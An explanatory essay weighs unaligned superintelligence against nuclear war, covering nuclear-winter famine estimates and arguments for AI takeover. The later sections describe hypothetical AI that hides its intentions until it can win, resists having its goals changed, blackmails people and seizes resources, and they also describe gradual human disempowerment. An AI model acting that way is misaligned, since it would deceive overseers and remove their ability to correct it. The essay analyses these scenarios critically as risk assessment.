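# Is unaligned superintelligence a risk on the scale of nuclear war, and how does it weigh against the promised utopia?

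## What is being compared

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Apart from a short preamble about opening up discussion, the open letter is one sentence long. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

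More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, also signed. Some signatories knew the nuclear side of the comparison well, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Meta as the company whose leaders did not sign.

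The sentence gives no death toll, probability, date or policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that it was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks and how to prevent them. A long list of proposals, Hendrycks said, "dilutes the message". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have signed in good faith, so the letter is evidence that many well-placed people rank the danger high, but not evidence for any particular number. The signatories also did not specify what might become extinct, as The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) noted, though the press release leaves little doubt that they meant humans.

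The sentence also pairs an outcome, extinction from AI, with an event, nuclear war, which might kill from a few hundred thousand to a few billion people.

Several of the signatories have since gone further. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced models, and that Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that a refusal would expose the appeal as a "bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies. Such suspicions are a reason to give less weight to what executives sign, but they have no bearing on how large the danger is, which has to be assessed separately.

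### Three meanings of "nuclear-scale"

These comparisons of AI with nuclear war make at least three different claims. The letter's "alongside" is weak, because it only puts the two on the same list, and items on a list can differ greatly in size. The headline of the Center's own press release went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote of a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, and Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, of threats to survival "on par with nuclear warfare". According to the Irish Times, the signatories asked for "the same urgency", and Hendrycks, in the press release, asked for "the same level of effort".

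Saying that unaligned superintelligence is a risk on the scale of nuclear war can be a claim about damage, expected loss or priority. The claim about damage is that an AI disaster, if it happened, would kill at least as many people as a nuclear war. Expected loss is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability that they occur. The claim about priority is that governments and the public should devote as much effort to AI as to nuclear war. Priority depends on expected loss but also on how much good the effort would do, since there is little reason to spend money and attention on even a large danger if nobody can reduce it.

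To see how much the claims can differ, suppose the world has eight billion people and consider both dangers over the same century.

| Invented figures | Nuclear war | Unaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 2 billion | 8 billion |
| Probability over the century | 10% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 200 million | 80 million |
| Share of the risk that a given budget would remove | one tenth | one half |
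| Expected deaths averted by that budget | 20 million | 40 million |

On these figures, superintelligence easily passes the damage test, with four times as many deaths as nuclear war. It fails the expected-loss test because its lower probability more than offsets the higher death toll. But the next unit of money does twice as much good against superintelligence as against nuclear war, so it would be better spent on AI risk. If the money did more good against nuclear war instead, that result would reverse, even with the same damage and probability.

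Much of the public argument about the statement mixes up these claims. The fact that extinction is worse than any war with survivors concerns damage and doesn't establish anything about expected loss. People who call the scenario far-fetched are disputing its probability, not the damage it would do. According to Bove, a common objection in 2023 was that talk of future extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias. This objection applies only to the priority claim, so a person could accept it and still believe that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

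The signatories put only one of the three, priority, in writing. The letter does not contain the arguments needed for the other two.

### The system and the outcomes

The letter refers to "AI" without specifying what kind. The comparison with nuclear war is easier to judge for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025, similarly defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to the petition, many leading AI companies aim to build such a system within the coming decade. Its signatories, 71,390 at one count, want development prohibited until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

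Alignment is the fit between the goals an AI pursues and what people want or need. An unaligned system pursues goals that conflict with those wants or needs, whether somebody built it to do harm or it turned out differently from its makers' plans. The system need not be malicious. If a hospital tells an AI to raise its patient-satisfaction scores, the AI might falsify the forms because that works best, without any grudge against the patients. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that far more capable systems might likewise seek more resources or continued operation without wanting them for their own sake, because these could be useful for almost any task. They add that it does not follow that every capable AI must do so.

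Some dangers from AI fall outside this definition. If a terrorist used a weaker AI to help design a pathogen, that would add to the "risk of extinction from AI" but would not involve unaligned superintelligence.

From here on, "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. The threshold comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The essay *the extinction tournament* gives the Mongol conquests and the Black Death as the nearest historical cases. Each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything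 in recorded history qualifies. A nuclear war that killed 500 million people would be the worst war ever fought, but it would not meet the threshold.

Extinction is the end of the human species. Sienicki and Sienicki take this literally, so one surviving village rules it out. The tournament's forecasters counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction. The death tolls under the two definitions are almost the same, but the definitions can differ on whether a disaster counts as extinction if it leaves a few thousand people in a remote place with some chance of recovery.

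An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt over the following centuries. Disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future, would be existential even if it happened amid material prosperity and nobody died. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how it could come about gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way of taking them back. The damage test in its simplest form has a serious weakness because it counts only deaths, so disempowerment without deaths would score zero.

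### Expected value, and whose interests count

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. If an operation has a 90% chance of lengthening a patient's life by ten years and a 10% chance of shortening it by forty, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 years gained. Five years is the average over many patients, each of whom gains ten years or loses forty.

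The expected result can thus be very different from the most likely one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies this to the remote possibility that experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, would destroy the Earth. The expected number of deaths is E = p × N, where p is the probability of destruction and N is the world's population, then about six billion. One published safety bound implied that E would not exceed 120 over ten years, which corresponds to a probability of at most two in a hundred million. By far the most likely outcome was that nobody would die, but an experiment with 120 expected deaths is hard to call harmless. For E to be well below one, p would have to be far smaller than one in six billion.

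The method is less reliable when the stakes are this large. Averages are useful to a surgeon who will see many patients, but humanity has only one future to risk. The method also counts a 1% chance of eight billion deaths as equal to the certain loss of 80 million people. Many would say the first is worse because humanity might not survive it.

How much worse extinction would be depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view, as used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the loss from extinction is the remaining lives of about eight billion people, and a large enough benefit to those same people could in principle justify some risk of it.

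The impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. On this view, the loss from extinction includes every later generation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* adds the loss of those generations to the immediate deaths as an "opportunity cost".

### If it existed, and as things stand

"How dangerous is unaligned superintelligence?" can mean two things. The conditional question is how bad things would be if such a system existed. The unconditional question is how much danger there is today, given that nobody knows whether anyone will build such a system or whether it would be unaligned. For this one route to disaster, the two fit together as follows:

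P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(unaligned, if built) × P(catastrophe, if built and unaligned)

The last factor, the chance that an unaligned superintelligence would kill billions, belongs to the conditional question. With invented values of 60%, 20% and 50%, the product is 6%. Suppose someone is certain that an unaligned superintelligence would kill billions, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence this century and a 5% chance that it would be unaligned. That person's answer is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.5%, which is a twelfth of the first estimate even though the last factor is twice as high.

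Sienicki and Sienicki insist on keeping the steps separate because evidence for one "does not automatically support the entire pathway". Sceptics make a similar mistake when they treat a low estimate for one step as an answer to the whole question. Roose reported in 2023 that some thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity's existence. That view, if correct, was reassuring about the near future but didn't settle what a much more capable system might do. By September 2026, some warnings also concerned the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which is an answer to the unconditional question. Other experts reject the scenarios themselves. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher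 who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, called them "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

Nuclear war has the same structure, except that one step is already settled because the weapons exist. It is still uncertain whether anyone will use them, how many they would use, and what the consequences would be. Hendrycks acknowledged the difference in the press release by comparing the present with the time before the atomic bomb, when scientists could still discuss what they were about to make.

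The two dangers also overlap. ABC News describes a 2025 report in which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command systems. They added that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access. A nuclear war started by an unaligned AI would fall under both dangers, so anyone adding them up has to count it under only one.

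### The order of the judgement

To compare the two risks, we first need to establish what a nuclear war would destroy and what an unaligned superintelligence could destroy. Likelihood comes second, because a probability means little until the outcome is specified. For example, the forecast probability of "catastrophe" can be many times higher than that of "extinction".

The next question is benefit, where superintelligence differs from nuclear war. Nobody wants a nuclear war for its own sake, whereas companies are trying to build superintelligence because they expect it to cure diseases, lengthen lives and create abundance. How those gains weigh against the possible losses can depend on whether one takes the person-affecting or the impersonal view. The last question is how much effort the danger deserves while the probabilities remain in dispute, and how much that effort could achieve.

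## Measuring the damage of a nuclear war

Hunger after a nuclear war could kill far more people than the explosions, so estimates of the death toll differ mainly in how much of the aftermath they include.

### Deaths from the explosions

A nuclear weapon releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, the heat can burn people and start fires kilometres away, while the shock wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. The amount of fallout, the radioactive debris that falls back to the ground, depends heavily on the height of the explosion. An explosion high in the air does the widest blast damage and leaves little fallout. An explosion at or near the surface, which an attacker might prefer against a buried target, throws up pulverised soil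 and buildings. Highly radioactive debris lands nearby within a day, and finer particles travel much further.

Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled six nuclear wars of increasing size. They estimated 27 million direct deaths if India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of roughly Hiroshima size over cities, and 360 million in a war that also draws in the United States' allies and China, with 4,400 larger weapons used on cities. They counted only deaths from the blasts, and the National Academies committee had no mandate to study fallout, so neither source estimates how many more people fallout would kill.

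### From burning cities to failed harvests

Most smoke from burning cities stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out within weeks. But if many fires merge into a firestorm, the column of hot air above it may carry soot into the stratosphere, a layer with almost no weather that begins roughly 12 kilometres up. Sunlight warms the soot there, so it rises further, spreads around the world and can stay for years. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists in the 1980s named this "nuclear winter".

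Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in three steps. They simulated how six quantities of soot would affect the climate, used the results in crop and fishery models, and calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive at the end of the second year.

| War | Weapons on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
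| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies, Russia, China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

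In the smallest war, calories from the main crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be the worst drop since records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90% within three or four years, and farmland is up to 15°C colder than normal. The study's best-known results, more than 2 billion deaths from an India–Pakistan war and more than 5 billion from a US–Russia war, come from the bottom three rows.

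Several assumptions raise these numbers. Every country stops trading food, and people eat all the stored food in the first year. Farmers don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and nobody produces food by methods that need little sunlight. Half the grain that animals would have eaten goes to people, but households waste as much food as before.

Other assumptions lower the estimates. Xia and colleagues assume that each government rations perfectly, giving as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest nothing. They also assume that farms have all the fuel and fertiliser they need and that radioactive contamination doesn't spoil any crops. They used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion without subtracting people killed by the bombs, so adding direct deaths to famine deaths counts some people twice.

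The assumption about trade matters most for the small war. According to the study's baseline, ending the food trade with harvests unchanged would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, without enough to eat. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where people eat some of the animals' grain. So for a war of that size, ending trade would do at least as much harm as the cold. Even in a larger war, with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world would still grow enough for everyone if people ate all the crops that now go to livestock, wasted no food at home and divided it equally between countries.

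A thinner ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, but this seems likely to kill far fewer people. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century.

### The dispute over soot

The National Academies committee examined the same chain from explosion to famine and found large uncertainties at every step. They accumulate because each step starts from the uncertain result of the one before. The committee ran no models of its own, gave no death toll, and concluded that present knowledge does not allow precise predictions for any given war. It considered the climate science relatively solid but found that much less is known about how modern cities burn and how societies would react. Errors there could make the famine estimates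 too high or too low.

The disagreement about fire is clearest in one much-studied case, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Mills, Toon and colleagues calculated that about 5 million tonnes of soot would rise into the stratosphere and suddenly cool the whole planet (*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, 2014). At Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated the fires in detail (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). Their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres and soon disappeared. None of their simulations led to a nuclear winter.

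However, when Reisner and colleagues left out the fire simulation and placed 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate results resembled the earlier ones. The two groups largely agree on what soot does once it is high enough, but disagree on whether the fires would lift it there. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how much there is to burn in a city and what kind of fire would result. Evidence from real fires has not settled it. Xia and colleagues point to recent forest fires in Canada and Australia, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere as the sun warmed it, while Reisner and colleagues cite large forest fires as support for their own conclusion.

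Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), varied the amount of fuel in their simulations. If each fire burned 1 gram of material per square centimetre of ground, the soot quickly washed out and had no effect on the global climate. If it burned 16 grams, and 100 such fires broke out at once and behaved like historical firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Wagman and colleagues work at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, so models from both sides of the debate can produce a nuclear winter.

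Researchers also disagree about how long the soot would stay aloft. Modellers express this as the time it takes for the amount to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Mills and colleagues calculated 8.7 years for soot in the stratosphere, while Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, found about three and a half. If 5 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, 2.8 million would remain after five years at the slower rate and 1.2 million at the faster one. A shorter winter would be much easier to survive on emergency measures.

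Cheung and colleagues used a Canadian climate model, not previously applied to nuclear war, to simulate the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot from fires in the United States and Russia. In the simulation, more than two thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, the world was on average only 0.2 to 0.6°C cooler than normal. Most studies of a full US–Russia war assume 150 million tonnes of soot, although Cheung and colleagues cite a range of 20 to 290 million. Their model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so their result gives reason to doubt the most severe forecasts for this amount of soot but does not refute them.

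Other recent work assumes that soot has already reached the stratosphere. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026) reports that a small nuclear war there would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, and Russia by about 5°C. The underlying paper, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, starts with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, according to its abstract. The result shows what would follow if fires lofted that much soot, but Reisner and colleagues dispute that they would.

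Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split dating from the 1980s between university researchers, who mostly expect a nuclear war to cause severe cooling, and weapons-laboratory researchers, who mostly do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because an attack makes little military sense if the cooling would starve the attacker's own country. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, notes that outsiders cannot easily check the calculations from Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory. Jehn also notes that a small number of researchers produced most of the studies predicting a nuclear winter, many of them from the same underlying data. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

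The famine estimates therefore depend on a large amount of soot reaching the stratosphere and staying there. This is doubtful for a small regional war, but more plausible for a war that sets hundreds of cities alight, because only some of the fires would need to become firestorms.

### How many of the famine deaths are preventable

Rivers and colleagues (2024), whose work Jehn summarises, modelled a severe nuclear winter in which trade continues and food production adapts quickly. They concluded that many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths could be prevented. The adaptations include moving hardy crops to places still warm enough, farming seaweed, building simple greenhouses and growing protein from microbes in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) adds that such foods could provide an adequate diet even for the poorest populations if production expands fast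 enough, but it forecasts starvation without preparation.

The response would have to be fast because the world's food stores would last only about nine months, but politics may be a bigger problem. When rice became scarce in 2007 and 2008, exporting countries restricted sales, and a nuclear war would put governments under far greater pressure to do the same. Farmers might also lose access to fertiliser and pesticides. Jehn reports that this could cut production by up to 70%, and part of that loss would be in addition to the losses from the cold.

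Jehn wrote with the help of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes these foods and has contributed much of the research on them, so the work warrants some caution. Still, Jehn does not predict that the world would cooperate, and says research is lacking on what would make cooperation more or less likely. Xia's 5.3 billion deaths and Rivers's best case differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about human behaviour, and climate models cannot resolve that difference.

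### Whether a nuclear war could end the species

In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of a list of 17 threats to health. According to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026), either "could end humanity as we know it". The phrase "as we know it" includes outcomes far short of extinction, such as a war that left a billion people in a ruined world.

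Most analysts expect survivors, and their reasons hold even if the pessimists are right about soot. In Xia's worst case, with no trade and hardly any adaptation, the remaining food still supports more than a billion people. Deaths from hunger stop once there is enough food for those who are left. The cold is worst in the first few years and fades over about a decade.

Geography also helps. In the National Academies committee's scenario for a large war, every explosion is in the Northern Hemisphere. Xia and colleagues found that Australia could keep feeding itself on wheat, and that New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, although both would probably receive many refugees. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) calculates that New Zealand could feed its whole population through the most severe nuclear winter by growing wheat and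 carrots on 38% of its cropland. It would have to expand production quickly, because the frost-resistant crops it grows now would supply only 29% of the energy its people need.

Even the forecasters' looser definition of extinction requires that fewer than 5,000 people remain. If a billion people survived at first, more than 99.9995% of them would later have to die, in every country and on every habitable island. Nobody can rule this out completely, because most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years and researchers keep finding new effects, such as frozen water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere. These dangers make a slow and miserable recovery more likely, but they give little reason to think that everyone would die.

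It is less certain whether the survivors could recover, and that decides whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe. If a population of 1.2 billion survivors grew by 1% a year, it would reach eight billion again after about 190 years. That assumes they can restore power, transport and working governments, which are harder to model than harvests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down food, water, energy and financial systems far from the explosions, because these systems depend closely on one another.

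### Three reference sizes

Xia's largest war is extreme relative to today's arsenals and should not be treated as typical of nuclear war. The National Academies committee assumed that countries would use about half of their available weapons, mostly against military targets outside cities. The committee's large war involves 2,000 warheads, 400 of which explode in or next to urban areas. Xia's largest war involves 4,400. The committee's regional war puts only 20 warheads in or near cities, while Xia's largest India–Pakistan war uses 500, although the two countries have about 330 in total. The committee stressed that real numbers could be more than double its own or less than half, and the treaty that limited US and Russian arsenals ended in February 2026.

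In the table below, the regional war and the worst case come from the first and last rows of Xia's results. The figures for the large war are Xia's results for 250 to 500 weapons on cities, chosen because that range includes the committee's 400. They are a rough substitute, since Xia placed those weapons in India and Pakistan. All figures assume a world population of 6.7 billion, and the entries on recovery are judgements.

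| | Deaths | Survivors | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional war | 27 million, or up to 280 million with famine | At least 6.4 billion | Good for the world as a whole; decades of rebuilding in the countries at war |
| Large war | 50–160 million, or 1–2.7 billion with famine | At least 4 billion | Likely but slow, and dependent on trade and working power grids |
| Worst case | 5.3–5.7 billion | 1–1.4 billion | Uncertain; probably centuries |

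The regional war falls short of the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. The large war passes it only if the soot reaches the stratosphere and governments fail to prevent the famine.

An estimate of the expected deaths from nuclear war should weight the deaths in each size of war by that war's probability. With invented chances of 70% for a regional war that kills 150 million people, 25% for a large war that kills 1.8 billion and 5% for a worst case that kills 5.5 billion, a nuclear war would kill 830 million people on average. Multiplying the probability of any nuclear war by the worst-case deaths is a common mistake, and here it would overstate the expected deaths more than sixfold. Leaving out the worst case would also be a mistake, because it accounts for a third of the average despite its low probability.

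## Measuring what an unaligned superintelligence could destroy

Xia and colleagues could estimate the damage of a nuclear war from known weapons, crops and food stores. No such data exist for an unaligned superintelligence, so any estimate rests on reasoning about how it would behave if it were built. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, most people worry less than the pessimists because they doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, not because they expect it to go well.

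### The argument for very large harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the book's reasoning to its thesis that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of explosive growth in machine intelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a related case in six premises. The strongest current version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They go further than Bostrom and think catastrophe is an easy prediction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Even their opponents at the AI company Mechanize write, in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that the book "comes closer than anything else to a canonical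 case for AI doom".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing cancer. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who plans carefully for his own future but doesn't care what he will suffer on any future Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very clever. The thesis removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, the assumption that anything so intelligent would work out what is right and do it. But it concerns only what is possible, and doesn't show that a superintelligence would be unkind.

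Yudkowsky and Soares try to close that gap by looking at how companies make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that engineers start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust them until the outputs score well, rather than writing goals into the model. This selects for good behaviour during training, which many different inner goals could produce. The book's main analogy is evolution. Early humans with a taste for sugar got more energy and survived more often, but once their descendants controlled their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win people's approval might, with enough power, drug them so that they expressed happiness. Most people still eat food that nourishes them, however, and the analogy shows only how training can miss its target, not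 how often or by how much.

Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A system that can work towards its goal tomorrow has a reason to keep existing until then and to stop people from giving it a different goal. MIRI's *The Problem* compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it in a deal.

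MIRI describes three ways such behaviour could kill people. The system could take the water, sunlight and land that people need. It could kill them as rivals because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or its machinery could multiply so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Yudkowsky and Soares compare our position to that of orangutans, whose forests people clear to use the land.

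How much an unaligned superintelligence would destroy depends largely on how far it would take its goal. If modest resources were enough, it would have little reason to seize the rest. If it cared about people even slightly, it could spare them while giving up very little, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the Chapter 5 resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. This is one of the less secure parts of their case. AI companies train their systems on human writing and reward considerate answers, so some faint concern for people seems at least possible.

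Another hope is that a superintelligence would trade with people instead of destroying them. In economic theory, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that this no longer holds when the stronger side has more to gain from overpowering the weaker one, and that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

None of this would matter much if people could stop the system. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people and never rest. Each week would give them nearly two centuries of thinking time. The need to run experiments would keep their technology from advancing that much faster, but MIRI still expects a conflict with humanity to resemble a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky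 and Soares believe that even an AI as smart as a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself almost instantly. It could act in the physical world by paying or blackmailing people. One language model with an account on the social network X acquired more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money to hire a server.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They compare the situation to a game against the chess engine Stockfish, in which people can predict the result but not the moves. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The complaint has some force. If intelligence means the ability to get one's way, a superintelligence wins by definition, but being very good at intellectual work is not the same as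 having power. Even Stockfish cannot win with only a king, so the analogy works only if the AI starts with enough money, machines and human helpers, or can acquire them unnoticed.

The final premise is that people would get no second try. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could solve alignment by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight solved their problems, if they could survive the errors. But a system with bad goals that was too weak to take over would have reason to behave well and wait, so tests on it would reveal little about what it would do once it was strong enough. With most technologies, lessons from small accidents help prevent large ones. Failures in weaker AI systems may provide some of those lessons too, though MIRI thinks many of the problems do not appear until systems are dangerous.

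If all these premises hold, people lose control to a system that has no use for them, but the premises don't establish how many people would die.

### Grades of outcome

Some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. The table therefore separates five grades of outcome and gives each an invented probability, assuming that an unaligned superintelligence exists.

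| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained accident | 40% | 10,000 | No |
| Mass death, after which survivors rebuild | 10% | 2 billion | No |
| Disempowerment | 30% | None | Yes |
| Extinction | 19% | 8 billion | Yes |
| Lasting suffering worse than extinction | 1% | None | Yes |

On these figures, the expected number of deaths is about 1.7 billion, almost all from extinction. The chance of an existential catastrophe is 50%. A count of deaths alone would leave out the third and fifth rows, which have a combined probability of 31%.

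In a contained accident, the system does damage but people notice and shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares would give this a probability far below 40%, because they expect a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it could be sure of winning. Mass death with recovery also requires the system to fail or stop partway, since survivors could hardly rebuild if it opposed them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could also lose power slowly, without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Even dictators need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep using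 people will lose out to rivals that don't. Those in power will then have less reason to keep the population healthy, educated or content. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can already be less responsive to their citizens for a similar reason.

Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Those people would still have an income, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

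Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy and markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. Gradual disempowerment could therefore end in extinction without any attack.

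*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause a slump or a revolt that halts the process. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would organise in time, because the companies that profit from AI would also gain influence over politics and public opinion. In their account, each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks, in which case the danger does not come from unaligned superintelligence.

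A future in which people lived on in misery with no way to end it would be worse than extinction. An indifferent superintelligence would have little reason to keep them alive for that, so this outcome seems to require a cruel human owner or a goal that involves people in some distorted way. The case for it is much weaker than the case for extinction, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason not to dismiss it. In the past, a regime or ideology that harmed people badly enough tended to destroy itself, because it needed them to work, fight and spread its ideas. That limit would disappear if AI did those things.

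### RAND's study of extinction

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how much harder, and also considers whether AI could cause the use of nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for such a scenario. They studied whether an AI could cause extinction and set aside whether it would try.

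The RAND researchers examined nuclear war, pandemics and the deliberate heating of the planet. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An engineered pandemic might be deadlier, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not determine whether such a pandemic was likely to cause extinction and "cannot rule out the possibility", according to passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

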